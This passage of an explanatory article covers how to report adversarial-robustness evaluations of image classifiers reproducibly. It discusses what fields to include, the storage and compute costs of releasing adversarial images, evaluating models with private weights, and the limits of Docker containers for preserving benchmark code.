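| The attack applied ε after standardisation. | hidden | The largest change in the saved images is about 1.6/255 instead of 8/255. |
| Altered images exceed the budget. | hidden | A short script finds them. |
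| The copy computes a different function. | hidden | Labels or logits disagree. |
| Conversion masked the gradients. | hidden | Gradient signs disagree, and PGD in JAX breaks many further images. |
| The attack code contains a local change that the team forgot to mention. | hidden | Rerunning the stated commit may give a different score. |
| Both attacks miss the same adversarial examples. | hidden | hidden |

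The one-line claim gives the attack, dataset, norm and budget, so a reader can compare the score with the leaderboard and would be suspicious of a figure like 95%. But it leaves out clean accuracy, so a reader can't tell how many of the errors come from the attack.

A reader can use the saved images to confirm the upper bound on robust accuracy, but not to tell how tight it is. To judge how thorough the search was, the reader must rely on the attack settings, the gradient comparison and the second attack. These fields matter most when a team claims its model is unusually robust.

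### What does a full report cost?

Most of the entries are settings that the team already has. The altered CIFAR-10 images take up little space:

$$10{,}000\times 3{,}072\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 123\ \text{MB}$$

For 5,000 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives about 3 GB. Saving the images as 8-bit files would take a quarter of the space, but rounding the pixels could make some successful attacks fail. Storing models is also cheap. When RobustBench offered more than 80 models, they took up about 24 GB, and Croce and colleagues paid two dollars a month for 100 GB of storage.

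Computing time can be a bigger obstacle. Testing the altered images on the original model takes only one forward pass per image, so there is little reason to skip it. A second attack in the training framework takes much longer. A team that doesn't have time to run it on every image could use a random sample of 1,000 and say so. If conversion has masked the gradients badly enough to raise the score by several points, the sample should still reveal it.

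The full table doesn't have to appear in the paper's main text. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one full of near-duplicates. The remaining settings and the results for each image can go in a supplement or a file released with the code.

Few readers will repeat the whole evaluation. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier defences. A 2026 NeurIPS call for papers invites reproductions and replications, which may give researchers more reason to do this work. Even so, readers are more likely to check a report if they can verify part of it with little effort than if they have to rerun everything.

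### Private weights

Some teams can't or won't release their model. RobustBench's maintainers can evaluate such a model privately, but everyone else has to trust their results. If the team publishes only the altered images, readers can check that they stay within the allowed pixel range and perturbation budget, but can't confirm that they fool the model.

A hosted version of the model that returns labels would let readers confirm each successful attack. NeurIPS mentions access to a hosted model as one way to make results reproducible. Without the weights, readers still can't compare gradients or run their own white-box attacks, so they have to take the failed attacks on trust. The team can also publish a checksum of the weights, which would later let an auditor with private access confirm that the file is the one the report describes. If the hosted model runs in a different framework or at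 lower precision than the tested model, the report should mention that.

ImageNet's licence prevents RobustBench from downloading the images automatically, so users have to get them from the source. A team that can't redistribute altered ImageNet images could publish the pixel changes and the image IDs. Readers with their own copy of the dataset could then rebuild the adversarial examples if they use the same preprocessing. Croce and colleagues already publish the IDs of the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses.

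### Containers preserve mistakes too

*Releasing research code*, a guide the NeurIPS code policy recommends, suggests Docker for sharing a complete environment. Docker packs a program into a container with the libraries it needs, so a reader can run the same framework versions years later. This is especially useful for a port, which may depend on two frameworks and a converter that work together only in certain versions. A container doesn't include the GPU, though, so rounding can still differ on another machine.

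A container also preserves any mistake in the program. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped the corrupted ImageNet images in one of its benchmarks, although they were already the right size. Croce and colleagues report that correcting this changed the order of the top two models. A container made in April 2022 would have reproduced the old order. That benchmark uses ordinary corruptions such as noise rather than adversarial attacks, but a container would also preserve an attack's wrong loss function or missing projection.

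Authors can make a container more useful by adding small tests with known answers. The tests could use a few saved images with the logits and gradients that the original model produced for them, and a toy model on which a correct attack must succeed. The expected values should come from the original framework or a hand calculation, because tests based on the port's own output will pass even when the port is wrong.
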